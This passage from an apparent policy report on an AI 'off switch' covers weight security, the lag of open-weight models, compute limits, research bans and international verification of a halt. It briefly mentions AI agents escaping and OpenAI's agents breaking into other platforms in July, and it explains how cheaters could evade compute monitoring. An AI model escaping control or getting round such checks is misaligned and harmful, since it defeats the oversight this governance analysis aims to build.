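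Who decides should depend on the trigger. If an AI agent escapes, a duty officer should be able to act within minutes. If a test result suggests that a whole class of models is dangerous, the president and Congress have time to decide, and the decision affects too many people to leave to an agency. If the law specified in advance which results require a response, and required the same response for every company whose model produced them, it would be harder for a president to single out an opponent or for a company to dispute the order.

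The law should also say who can end a halt. The June order ended after private negotiations, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't set out conditions for letting a system restart. A company losing money every day will press for an early restart, but the official who approves it will be blamed if the danger returns. An expiry date would force a decision. To renew the order, the government would have to show a judge what it had learned since the first order, and specialists who don't work for the company would have to confirm that the cause of the halt was still present.

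## Weights, open release and research that cannot be recalled

Nobody can recall weights or training methods once they have spread, so they have to be protected before the alarm. After it, a government can protect only what hasn't yet leaked.

### Protecting weights against a state

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five levels usually used to measure weight security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 most professional hackers making a moderate effort, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hackers, and level 5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. The report describes 38 distinct lines of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive was a co-author.

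In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, governments and data centres, published a first draft of a standard for level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its design keeps the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only approved code can run there, and staff need thorough vetting and must work in pairs.

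A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if the other measures failed. At 100 kilobits per second, for example, a thief would need about two and a half years to copy one terabyte. Such a limit suits a model used mainly for a company's own research, which is the main case the standard is meant for. It would be far too low for a model with millions of customers.

Companies can't put this security in place quickly, because they have to build shielded facilities, vet staff and persuade chip designers to add protections that current chips lack. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend partly on the server's main processor to keep other software away from the weights, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand a physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private vetting can keep out a state's agents without government help.

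The task force began work in March 2025. It wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. But a company that had made all the preparations would still finish a month late if it had six months' warning and took one month to decide and six to activate level 5.

Current security is much weaker. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. In a talk, *Security*, Thiergart placed most of them slightly lower, between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. She added that companies don't publish this information. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard, but that doesn't commit either company to meeting it. The commentary also describes a reported breach in April, when unauthorised users used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's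 Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Using a model is less serious than stealing its weights, but a company that can't keep strangers out of a restricted model is unlikely to keep out a determined state. Officials planning a halt should allow for the possibility that another government already has a copy of a leading model.

A halt would make some weights easier to protect, because much of the difficulty comes from using them every day, on thousands of chips and with hundreds of staff. If a company withdraws a model completely, it can encrypt the file, put it on a few disconnected drives and lock them in a vault. This could take days instead of years. But it would not undo earlier thefts, and the company would first have to find every checkpoint, which took OpenAI ten days in July.

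Developers might also make stolen weights useless by tying a model to particular hardware. The chip could hold a secret key that the model needs to run. In 2025 this idea still had no working prototype, according to Barnett and colleagues, and it would require new chips, so it couldn't protect today's models.

### How far open models trail

Weights can also spread without theft, because developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to download, run and modify. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail closed ones by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached the same scores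 earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model, released in June, matched an OpenAI model from six months earlier. In the spring CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

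The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. A range of three to eight months is reasonable for planning, though the true gap could be larger.

Suppose the United States halts its leading developers on 1 January 2027 and nobody else stops. If open developers keep up their pace, they will publish a model as good as the best American one between April and September. They might slow down, because some of them may rely on training on the answers of stronger closed models, and the halt would leave them no newer ones to copy. Even so, a halt that covers only a few companies gains months rather than years before anyone can download a model as good as the ones those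 companies stopped selling.

The downloaded version would also be harder to control. AISI points out that after release a developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also strip out its refusals, though GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI's testers asked it to develop a software exploit. By October its successor, GLM-5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and no halt can now remove that ability.

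### The case for open release

Open models do a great deal of good. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone without a signal. Organisations can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and researchers can study it in ways that closed models don't allow. Openness also makes it harder for a few companies to control access to AI, and such control is one of the dangers that a halt is supposed to reduce.

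Open models could make a halt easier to bear. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model keeps it when the developer shuts down, which gives it a fallback that most organisations lack. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt in a week and hospitals can't.

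Most of these benefits come from models well below the frontier, so limiting the release of the most dangerous models would leave those benefits largely intact. Defence against hackers is the hard case, because defenders need strong models for the same reasons attackers do. A developer could instead give vetted defenders access to a hosted model, but they would then depend on that developer, and a halt might cut off their access when they needed it most.

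Limits on open release need no new technology, because a developer only has to refrain from publishing a file. The obstacles are political. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. A US ban would have stopped the release of Amazon's Ergo but not of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months more advanced. Alternatively, developers could more safely publish a model that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes, but this idea too has no working prototype.

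### How much spread is too much

Barnett and Scher ask what level of proliferation would make an off switch infeasible. The number of copies matters less than what a single copy can do and how much hardware that takes.

An off switch cannot stop people from using a particular dangerous model after even one public release of its weights. A single copy already runs on too few chips for outsiders to notice. It may not need special chips for long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

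An off switch for further progress can keep working after model weights have spread much more widely, as long as the next advance requires a large site that officials can find. It stops working when people can download a model that does AI research largely by itself and run it on enough unregistered chips. Enough of those chips may already be available. Those smuggled into China could run about 28,000 copies of a large model, almost as many as there are agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, though this would leave few chips for the copies' experiments.

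A model that can do AI research fully autonomously doesn't seem to exist yet, since even Claude does none of Anthropic's research that way. But if research comes close to full automation by the end of 2027, as Benjamin Todd's extrapolation suggests, and open models stay three to eight months behind, a model that capable would become available for anyone to download sometime between about March and August 2028. Level 5 security might not be ready by then, and chips with built-in controls certainly wouldn't have replaced older ones. Until the older chips are replaced, an off switch would depend on developers not publishing the model.

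Barnett and Scher suggest using tests to decide whether to release a model, such as a test of whether it speeds up AI research fivefold. An evaluator could give the model a few hundred chips and no human help, and measure how much it improved a smaller model in a month. A government could prepare that test now, but the evaluator would have to run it before the model is released.

### A compute limit has to shrink

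Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed limit on training gradually stops less. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. To keep the same effect, a limit would have to fall at the same rate:

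limit after *t* months = original limit × ½^(t/8)

Suppose a government bans any training run as large as 100,000 H200 chips working for three months. The table shows how many chips could produce an equally capable model in the same time. The second column assumes that algorithmic research continues at its historical pace, the third that AI has doubled that pace, and the fourth that a halt cuts it to one third.

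| Years after the limit | Compute halves every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 12,500 | 71,000 |
| 2 | 12,500 | 1,600 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 200 | 35,000 |
| 5 | 550 | 3 | 18,000 |

At the historical rate, the run would fit within the 760 chips of the BIS export rule after about four years and eight months. At the faster rate, it would take two years and four months. Both figures are extrapolations, and the faster rate especially may not hold for that long. But the estimate's data end in 2023, before AI did much of the research, so the historical rate is probably too slow for late 2026.

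Each time the limit is lowered, it covers more sites, and the added sites are harder to find and more likely to belong to universities or ordinary businesses. A law could lower the limit automatically every few months unless experts certified that algorithms had improved more slowly than expected. Without such a law, officials would have to win the same political argument for every reduction, against more opponents each time.

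The limit also has to count the computation used in post-training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.3 as for GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training. A rule that covered only the initial training run would have missed those gains.

Better algorithms weaken a halt to chip production in the same way. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate and only 59% of the world's chips still worked after five years, those chips could do about 107 times as much as all the world's chips do today (0.59 × 2^7.5).

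### Keeping methods secret

A compute limit would stay effective longer if new methods spread more slowly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways in which an outsider could obtain an AI company's methods. A method is harder to guard than a file of weights because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on. Workshop participants thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

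A stolen method stays useful longer than stolen weights because the thief can apply it to each new model. The thief still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, so controls on chips make leaks less damaging.

The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know everything. Companies could soon adopt RAND's lower levels of protection, which involve ordinary measures such as telling only the teams that need to know. The highest level requires isolated buildings, vetted staff, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. Such facilities can take years to build and accredit. Researchers would also find it much harder to combine ideas from different teams, which would slow research. That might be an advantage during a halt, though a company in a race would consider it a loss.

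### Can anyone enforce a ban on research?

Governments could go further and prohibit some research. Barnett and colleagues propose banning specified lines of algorithmic research and monitoring researchers' computers. The options on their list that would be quicker to set up are tracking where leading researchers work, in case some join a secret project, and instructing AI models to refuse to help with algorithmic research.

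Instructing models to refuse to help with AI research may be the fastest way to slow it. Claude helps with most of Anthropic's AI research, so a company that blocked such help would lose much of its speed within days. The few companies with the best closed models could do this on short notice. Each release of a strong open model would make the measure less effective, because researchers could switch to that model and remove its refusals.

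Many people will object that research bans are unenforceable. Anyone can come up with an idea, run small experiments on a desktop computer, and publish a banned paper anonymously. Such bans are also hard to define, since a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the same for a harmless medical model. In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a constitutional challenge. A government that wanted to continue the research in secret could exempt its own scientists.

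These objections show that some research would evade a ban, but the ban could still be useful. Most researchers obey the law, and they depend on salaries, conferences and large computers that officials can monitor. Testing whether an idea works at scale usually requires many chips. In the table, slowing research to a third of its historical rate extends the time before the run fits on 760 chips from under five years to about 14. Even a ban that stopped only half the progress would extend that time to more than nine years. A ban would not stop a determined state, so it can't replace controls on chips.

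As legal precedents for secrecy, Barnett and Scher cite the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the US government keep a patent application secret, and the doctrine that some nuclear information is classified from the moment someone creates it. They also cite programmes that gave former Soviet weapons scientists reasons not to work on nuclear technology. Paying AI researchers to do other work would be expensive, but it would need far less surveillance than a ban. Officials could offer the first contracts within weeks if they already had the money and knew whom to approach. They would have to reach researchers before a secret project did, because nobody can take back what a researcher has already shared with one.

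## Making a halt international and checking it

A halt in one country lasts only as long as that country's lead. Suppose American developers stop with a six-month lead while Chinese developers carry on. The Chinese developers will catch up in six months at their current pace, or in nine if they slow to two-thirds of that pace because they have no newer American models to copy. After that, each month of the halt puts the United States further behind, and its leaders will come under heavy pressure to end it.

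In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months. A joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. The six-month estimate may already be too high, since in early December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the closed models on the market.

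### What would persuade a second country

Before joining an American halt, China would want evidence that the United States had stopped. Announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't be enough, because Chinese officials would suspect a secret project at the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. American officials would suspect the same of China.

Each government would also need to know that it could catch the other cheating in time. Arms control experts use the term breakout time for how long a cheater needs to get from permitted activities to a dangerous capability. A halt protects its members only if:

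detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose a cheater's breakout time is 12 months, inspectors take 4 months to notice, and governments take 5 months to agree on and carry out a response. That leaves 3 months to spare. If AI doubled the speed of the cheater's research, the breakout time would fall to 6 months and the response would come 3 months too late.

Both governments would worry about spying. An inspector who can read everything on a chip can also copy the model running on it, so a careless check could spread the weights a halt is meant to contain.

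The two sides would also disagree about who gains. A freeze at today's level would keep Chinese companies behind American ones, but many Americans would object to giving up the chance to pull further ahead. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead among their plan's drawbacks.

### Promises take days and checks take years

The times below are rough estimates, counted from the moment when leaders agree in principle.

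| Part | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment to start no new frontier training runs | Days | Making companies comply, since the US government may lack the legal power |
| Hotline | Weeks | Staffing it and agreeing what an alert means |
| Exchange of lists of the largest sites, with first visits | Weeks to months | Choosing inspectors and settling what they may see |
| Permanent inspectorate | One to four years | Recruiting, training and passing national laws |
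| Instruments that both sides trust | Several years | Letting each side's experts take the equipment apart |
| Ways to tell permitted from forbidden computing | Unknown | Unfinished research |

Nuclear history suggests that the parts of a halt that can be set up quickly are worth having but easy to abandon. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspectors, about ten weeks after President Eisenhower proposed a pause. The pause lasted almost three years. Then the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and within days it began a large series of tests it had prepared in secret.

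The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line working by the end of August. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Inspectorates and the laws that support them can take years to set up. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and its new inspectorate began work in June 1997. Congress took until October 1998 to pass the law that applied the convention to American companies. Instruments can take even longer. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, developed equipment that could confirm the presence of weapons material without revealing a warhead's design. They built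 prototypes, but no inspector used one under a treaty.

A freeze on new training runs is quick to announce but hard to check, because a data centre that switches from training to answering customers' questions may draw almost as much power as before. Leaders who wanted to show good faith within days could instead switch off a few of their largest training sites, and rivals could use satellites to check that the buildings had cooled.

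### From a list of sites to an idle data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks for governments: checking that declared computing follows the rules, and checking that nobody is computing in secret. The study, led by researchers at RAND, covers rules on computing that uses thousands of chips for months.

Each country first declares its sites, with the number, type and serial numbers of the chips at each. Rivals then compare the declaration with what they already know from satellites, sales records and spies. They should finish their own lists of the country's sites before it makes the declaration and keep them secret, because a government that doesn't know which of its sites a rival has found takes a bigger risk by leaving one out.

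Next, inspectors count the chips. They can sample servers, as they would for a national register, but they also need to know that the chips have not moved between visits. The IAEA has long done this for nuclear material, and uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. Inspectors would have to count broken chips as working ones until someone had watched them being destroyed. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

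Confirming that chips are off is the easiest check, and it reveals no trade secrets. Inspectors can seal the circuit breakers, read the electricity meter and use satellites to look for waste heat. This works much better if the whole site is off. A site with 100,000 chips uses about 150 megawatts at full load. If its meter is accurate to 0.5%, an operator could hide 750 kilowatts in the error, enough to run 500 chips, or about 31 copies of a large model. At a site that should be using almost no power, 750 kilowatts would be obvious.

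Officials could therefore check a complete shutdown with existing personnel and equipment, once they have a list of sites and the right to enter them. A selective halt also needs a fourth step, checking what the remaining chips are doing.

### Telling permitted from forbidden computing

Most plans would let existing models keep answering questions while banning the training of new ones. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher described three ways to distinguish training from answering questions and called the research early-stage. One of them relies on security features inside the chips, which states may be able to defeat.

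Another is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which hampers large training runs much more than inference. Suppose the groups in a training run exchange one terabyte at every step over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. Each exchange takes more than five minutes, so a run of 100,000 steps would spend about a year waiting. But researchers are developing methods that exchange data less often. If the groups exchanged data only once every 100 steps, the wait would fall to under four days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such progress may make it difficult to exempt even sites with a few hundred chips from monitoring.

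Inspectors could also re-run part of the work. The operator declares what its chips did and keeps records, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the pieces are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The operator could still do undeclared work, so inspectors would need to compare the declared total with the site's power use. They would also have to allow for small differences in results, because even an honest re-run doesn't always match the original exactly.

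Baker and colleagues recommend using several methods together, so that a cheater has to defeat all of them. They describe six largely independent layers: features on the chip, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

| Method | What it can show | What anyone has demonstrated |
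|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | A large site exists and is running | Governments and private analysts already use both |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Declared chips are present and switched off | Decades of use at nuclear and missile sites |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | A secret site or a false declaration | Long use in arms control, with uneven results |
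| Slower links between chips | Chips can't easily train a large model together | Ordinary equipment can limit the speed, but new training methods may get round it |
| Re-running samples of work | The declared work really happened | Research, with problems still to solve |
| Network taps and sensors | No extra work is hidden among the declared work | Some parts exist, but not a complete system |
| Security features on chips | A signed record of what the chip did | Commercial versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

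Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that the methods based on people needed relatively little preparation, but that cheaters could probably get around those based on chips and devices until much more research was done. Later work, such as the 2026 study of chip tampering by Ilhan and colleagues, hasn't removed that obstacle. Governments that wanted a selective halt today would have to rely on inspectors and informants, and switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't vouch for.

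### The draft treaty

The most detailed plan is the full version of *An International Agreement* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It aims to prevent superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using today's AI. The draft measures training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

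- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are strict. A training run that uses 100,000 H100 chips for three months exceeds the upper limit by a factor of nearly 800, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

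Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are. The timetable would begin with the biggest sites.

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering such sites |
|---|---|---|
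| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls roughly when a site of that size could finish a forbidden run. The draft isn't fully consistent, because its main text allows only 120 days for registering and moving everything, while an appendix gives the smallest groups two years.

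Meeting the first deadline depends on work done before the treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues assume that governments will already be monitoring every site with more than 1,000 H100s, and will have trained staff and prepared buildings to receive chips. A government that started its register on Day 1 would miss the deadlines for the most dangerous sites.

The United States and China would lead a council in which each had a veto. A technical body beneath it could tighten the limits immediately, but keeping them tighter for more than 30 days would require the council's agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might be unable to sign, so the draft suggests copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. If a country tried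 to build superintelligence, others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes.

The treaty would restrict research too, since better algorithms would undermine the limits. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher calls this one of the plan's weak points.

Progress since August 2025 has weakened the draft's upper limit on compute. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. By December 2026, a run at the upper limit could therefore match one that needed more than four times as much compute in August 2025. The limit was meant to be slightly below the August 2025 frontier, but a run at the limit would now exceed that frontier.

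The other problem is inference, since the draft treaty lets existing models keep running. In August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much, but a year later Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research. A treaty signed now would have to stop such models from doing AI research while letting them do other work. Scher and colleagues expect that restriction to be much harder to check than a ban on training.

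### If leaders wait for a disaster

Three people who helped write the treaty had earlier described what a halt might look like if governments acted only after AI had become very advanced and done serious harm. In this "last-minute wake-up" plan from Barnett and colleagues, governments would deal with the immediate emergency, then set up worldwide monitoring of compute.

How much AI use could continue would depend on how well verification worked by then. Governments would also need to control inference and further training, because the dangerous models would already exist. They would have to ban some research and keep the strongest models from spreading. Barnett and colleagues hope to leave personal computers alone, but concede this may not be possible if dangerous models have spread or need little compute.

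The plan is politically realistic because it needs no agreement until the danger is obvious. But it gives engineers and inspectors the hardest version of the job and the least time to do it. The fewer verification methods are ready when the halt begins, the more harmless systems governments must switch off.

### Limits based on breakout time

Some advocates of a pause would set the limits by breakout time instead of by a fixed number of operations. They take the idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Before the deal, Iran's breakout time, the time it would have needed to produce enough material for a bomb, was two or three months. The deal restricted its centrifuges and its stock of uranium to extend this to at least a year, long enough for other countries to notice and respond.

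For AI, negotiators would ask how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted models and chips to a dangerous system. They might aim for two or three years, so that even a badly wrong estimate would leave about one year. The parties could then trade one restriction against another. A treaty that allowed stronger models would have to allow fewer chips, and a leaked discovery that made training more efficient would automatically require tighter limits.

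This approach focuses on what matters to a rival, but nobody knows how to measure breakout time for AI. Nuclear engineers can calculate how fast a given set of centrifuges will enrich uranium, while forecasters disagree even about how much AI is speeding up research now. Each advance also makes the next one faster, so a freeze at a higher level of capability leaves disproportionately less breakout time.

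If AI research comes close to full automation by the end of 2027, the breakout time from today's best models may be about a year. Deleting those models' weights would lengthen it only a little, because a cheater could download an open model three to eight months behind. Most of the extra time would have to come from restricting chips and research.

The Iran deal also shows how much inspectors depend on existing institutions. Negotiators concluded it in July 2015, and it took full effect in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had made the required changes. The IAEA had already existed since 1957 and had been entitled to inspect Iran's declared sites since 1974. An interim deal had given its inspectors daily access to the main enrichment plants from early 2014. Even with this preparation, Iran had another nine months after January 2016 to accept a larger group of 130 to 150 inspectors.

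No comparable agency exists for AI chips. National testing centres such as CAISI have some of the necessary experts but no right to enter a foreign data centre.

Some of the deal's rules would also be too slow for AI chips. If Iran objected to an inspection at an undeclared site, the dispute could last up to 24 days. Traces of nuclear material would probably survive that long, but a crew with a few trucks could remove 1,000 chips overnight. The draft AI treaty suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

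The Iran nuclear deal's collapse had little to do with its inspections. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments when the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Even verification that shows a rival is complying can't stop a new government from deciding it wants a different deal.

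### US and Chinese talks in late 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

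Trump and President Xi Jinping then met at the White House. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese government's own statement still called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Since the two governments use different names for the technology, they will need some time to agree on what counts as a forbidden training run.

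On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). It is unclear whether Washington would have had to notify Beijing, or how soon, if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese platform in July.

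The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Three days before the summit, the US had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

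The governments have announced no limits on training, no exchange of site lists and no inspections. Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path to their treaty. The first two stages include a joint declaration and secure channels, and the third includes negotiations on limits. The two countries have begun the early work, but they haven't agreed that it should lead to a halt. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

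### Would rivals cheat or refuse?

Sceptics have good historical evidence that states cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and built a bomb. States have more to gain from AI than from either kind of weapon, because the winner might get a lasting economic and military advantage.

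Supporters of a treaty can reply that the biological convention had no inspectors, and that a large AI project is harder to hide than a laboratory. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. Such a site would need two and a half years to complete a run that takes 100,000 chips three months. A site with 1,000 chips might escape notice but would need 25 years for the same run.

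That margin would shrink if research continued. After two years at the historical rate of progress, the site with 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in under four months. A cheater might also use a data centre belonging to its armed forces or intelligence services. The draft treaty allows lighter inspections there because neither country would accept stricter ones, yet a rival would most expect cheating at these sites.

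Informants could help fill the gap. If a secret project employs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that someone will is 99%. With 50 people, it falls to about 40%. In practice, employees' decisions aren't independent, and a state can choose loyal employees and threaten their families. More importantly, AI is reducing the number of people a project needs. Whistleblowers and interviews are among the few methods ready for use today, but they will become less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

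Governments' refusal to agree to a halt may be a bigger obstacle than cheating. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to one, and Bessent's remarks suggest that the US government still isn't. Scher also concedes that arms control is an imperfect model, since governments own nuclear weapons but private companies own most advanced AI.

The main reply is that superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, so a government that understood the risk would want to stop for its own sake. This persuades only leaders who doubt they could control the system. Leaders who expect to control it have a reason to race, so inspections would have to deter them by making secret progress too slow to be worth the risk.

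Governments can also change their minds quickly after a shock. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which led bitter rivals to cooperate. The test ban that followed in 1963 left out underground explosions, which were too hard to detect from abroad. Negotiators could similarly limit a first AI agreement to sites large enough for each side to find without the other's help, then add smaller sites as verification improves.

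## What to prepare before anyone decides to halt

The table sorts the parts of an off switch by what to do about each now. It assumes six months' warning and one month to decide, which leaves five months for building. The lead times are rough estimates for work at an ordinary pace.

| Part | Lead time | Would a crash programme help? | State in late 2026 | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inventories and tested shutdowns at AI companies | Months | Yes | Companies can withdraw a model within hours but may miss copies | Build now |
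| Security against theft of weights by states | Two years or more | A little | Most companies are well below the top level | Build now |
| Tests that decide whether developers may publish a model's weights | Months | Partly | The US has no limits on open release | Build now |
| List of the largest US sites, with contacts | Weeks | Yes | No official list | Build now |
| Full register of chips | One to two years | Partly | Congress is considering location checks, but only for chips abroad | Build now |
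| Disconnects for each data centre tenant | Weeks to two years | Partly | Many sites have switches, but leases may not let operators use them | Build now |
| Generator rules | Two to three years | Partly | Regulators are working on the opposite problem | Build now, starting with new AI sites |
| Government duty desk | About a year | Partly, with borrowed staff | No agency clearly has the job | Build now |
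| Fallbacks for essential services | Months to years | A little | Few organisations seem ready | Build now |
| Warning channel with China | Weeks | Yes | Agreed in September, staffing unclear | Build now |
| Trained inspectors | One to four years | Partly | No agency inspects AI chips | Build a small national team now |
| Ways to check a selective halt | Several years or unknown | Unpredictable | Partial prototypes | Fund the research now |
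| Legal power to order a halt | Weeks after a shock, otherwise years | Yes, but the law may be worse | The main bill is in committee and omits training | Pass it and leave it dormant |
| Drafted orders and standards for ending a halt | Weeks to months | Yes | The main bill has no standard for restarting | Prepare and leave dormant |
| Pause agreement between companies | About three months | A little | Antitrust law discourages one | Prepare and leave dormant |
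| Operating licences in chips | Four to eight years | A little | No working prototype | Design and test now, leave dormant |
| Order to stop making AI chips | Days at home, much longer abroad | Partly | Chipmaking countries have no agreement | Draft and leave dormant |
| Blocking models from helping with AI research | Days | Already fast | Works only for closed models | Improvise |
| Public promise to start no new training runs | Days | Already fast | Neither the US nor China has made one | Improvise |
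| Contracts that pay AI researchers to do other work | Weeks | Yes | Needs money and a list of names | Improvise |

Some parts are in the "build now" group even though they could be built within five months. Officials can compile a list of sites and contacts in weeks, but if an agent escapes, they may have only hours. A test for open release is useless if it is ready only after the dangerous model has been published.

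A government that can't afford everything should begin with weight security and pre-release testing, because they prevent permanent losses. It should then turn to the parts with the longest lead times, such as chip licences.

### The smallest useful off switch

One answer to Barnett and Scher's question about the smallest off switch worth having is a switch that lets the US government stop the training and running of named frontier models at the largest American developers within a day, and keep them stopped for three months. It would need:

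- a law that lets a named official act on credible evidence of danger, and that covers training, internal use and data centre operators
- a list of the largest sites, with someone to call at each
- shutdown procedures that every developer tests without warning the teams involved
- a duty desk of about 15 people, and perhaps 100 inspectors who can seal circuit breakers and read electricity meters
- a few older models that keep running for essential services
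- a standard for letting stopped models restart

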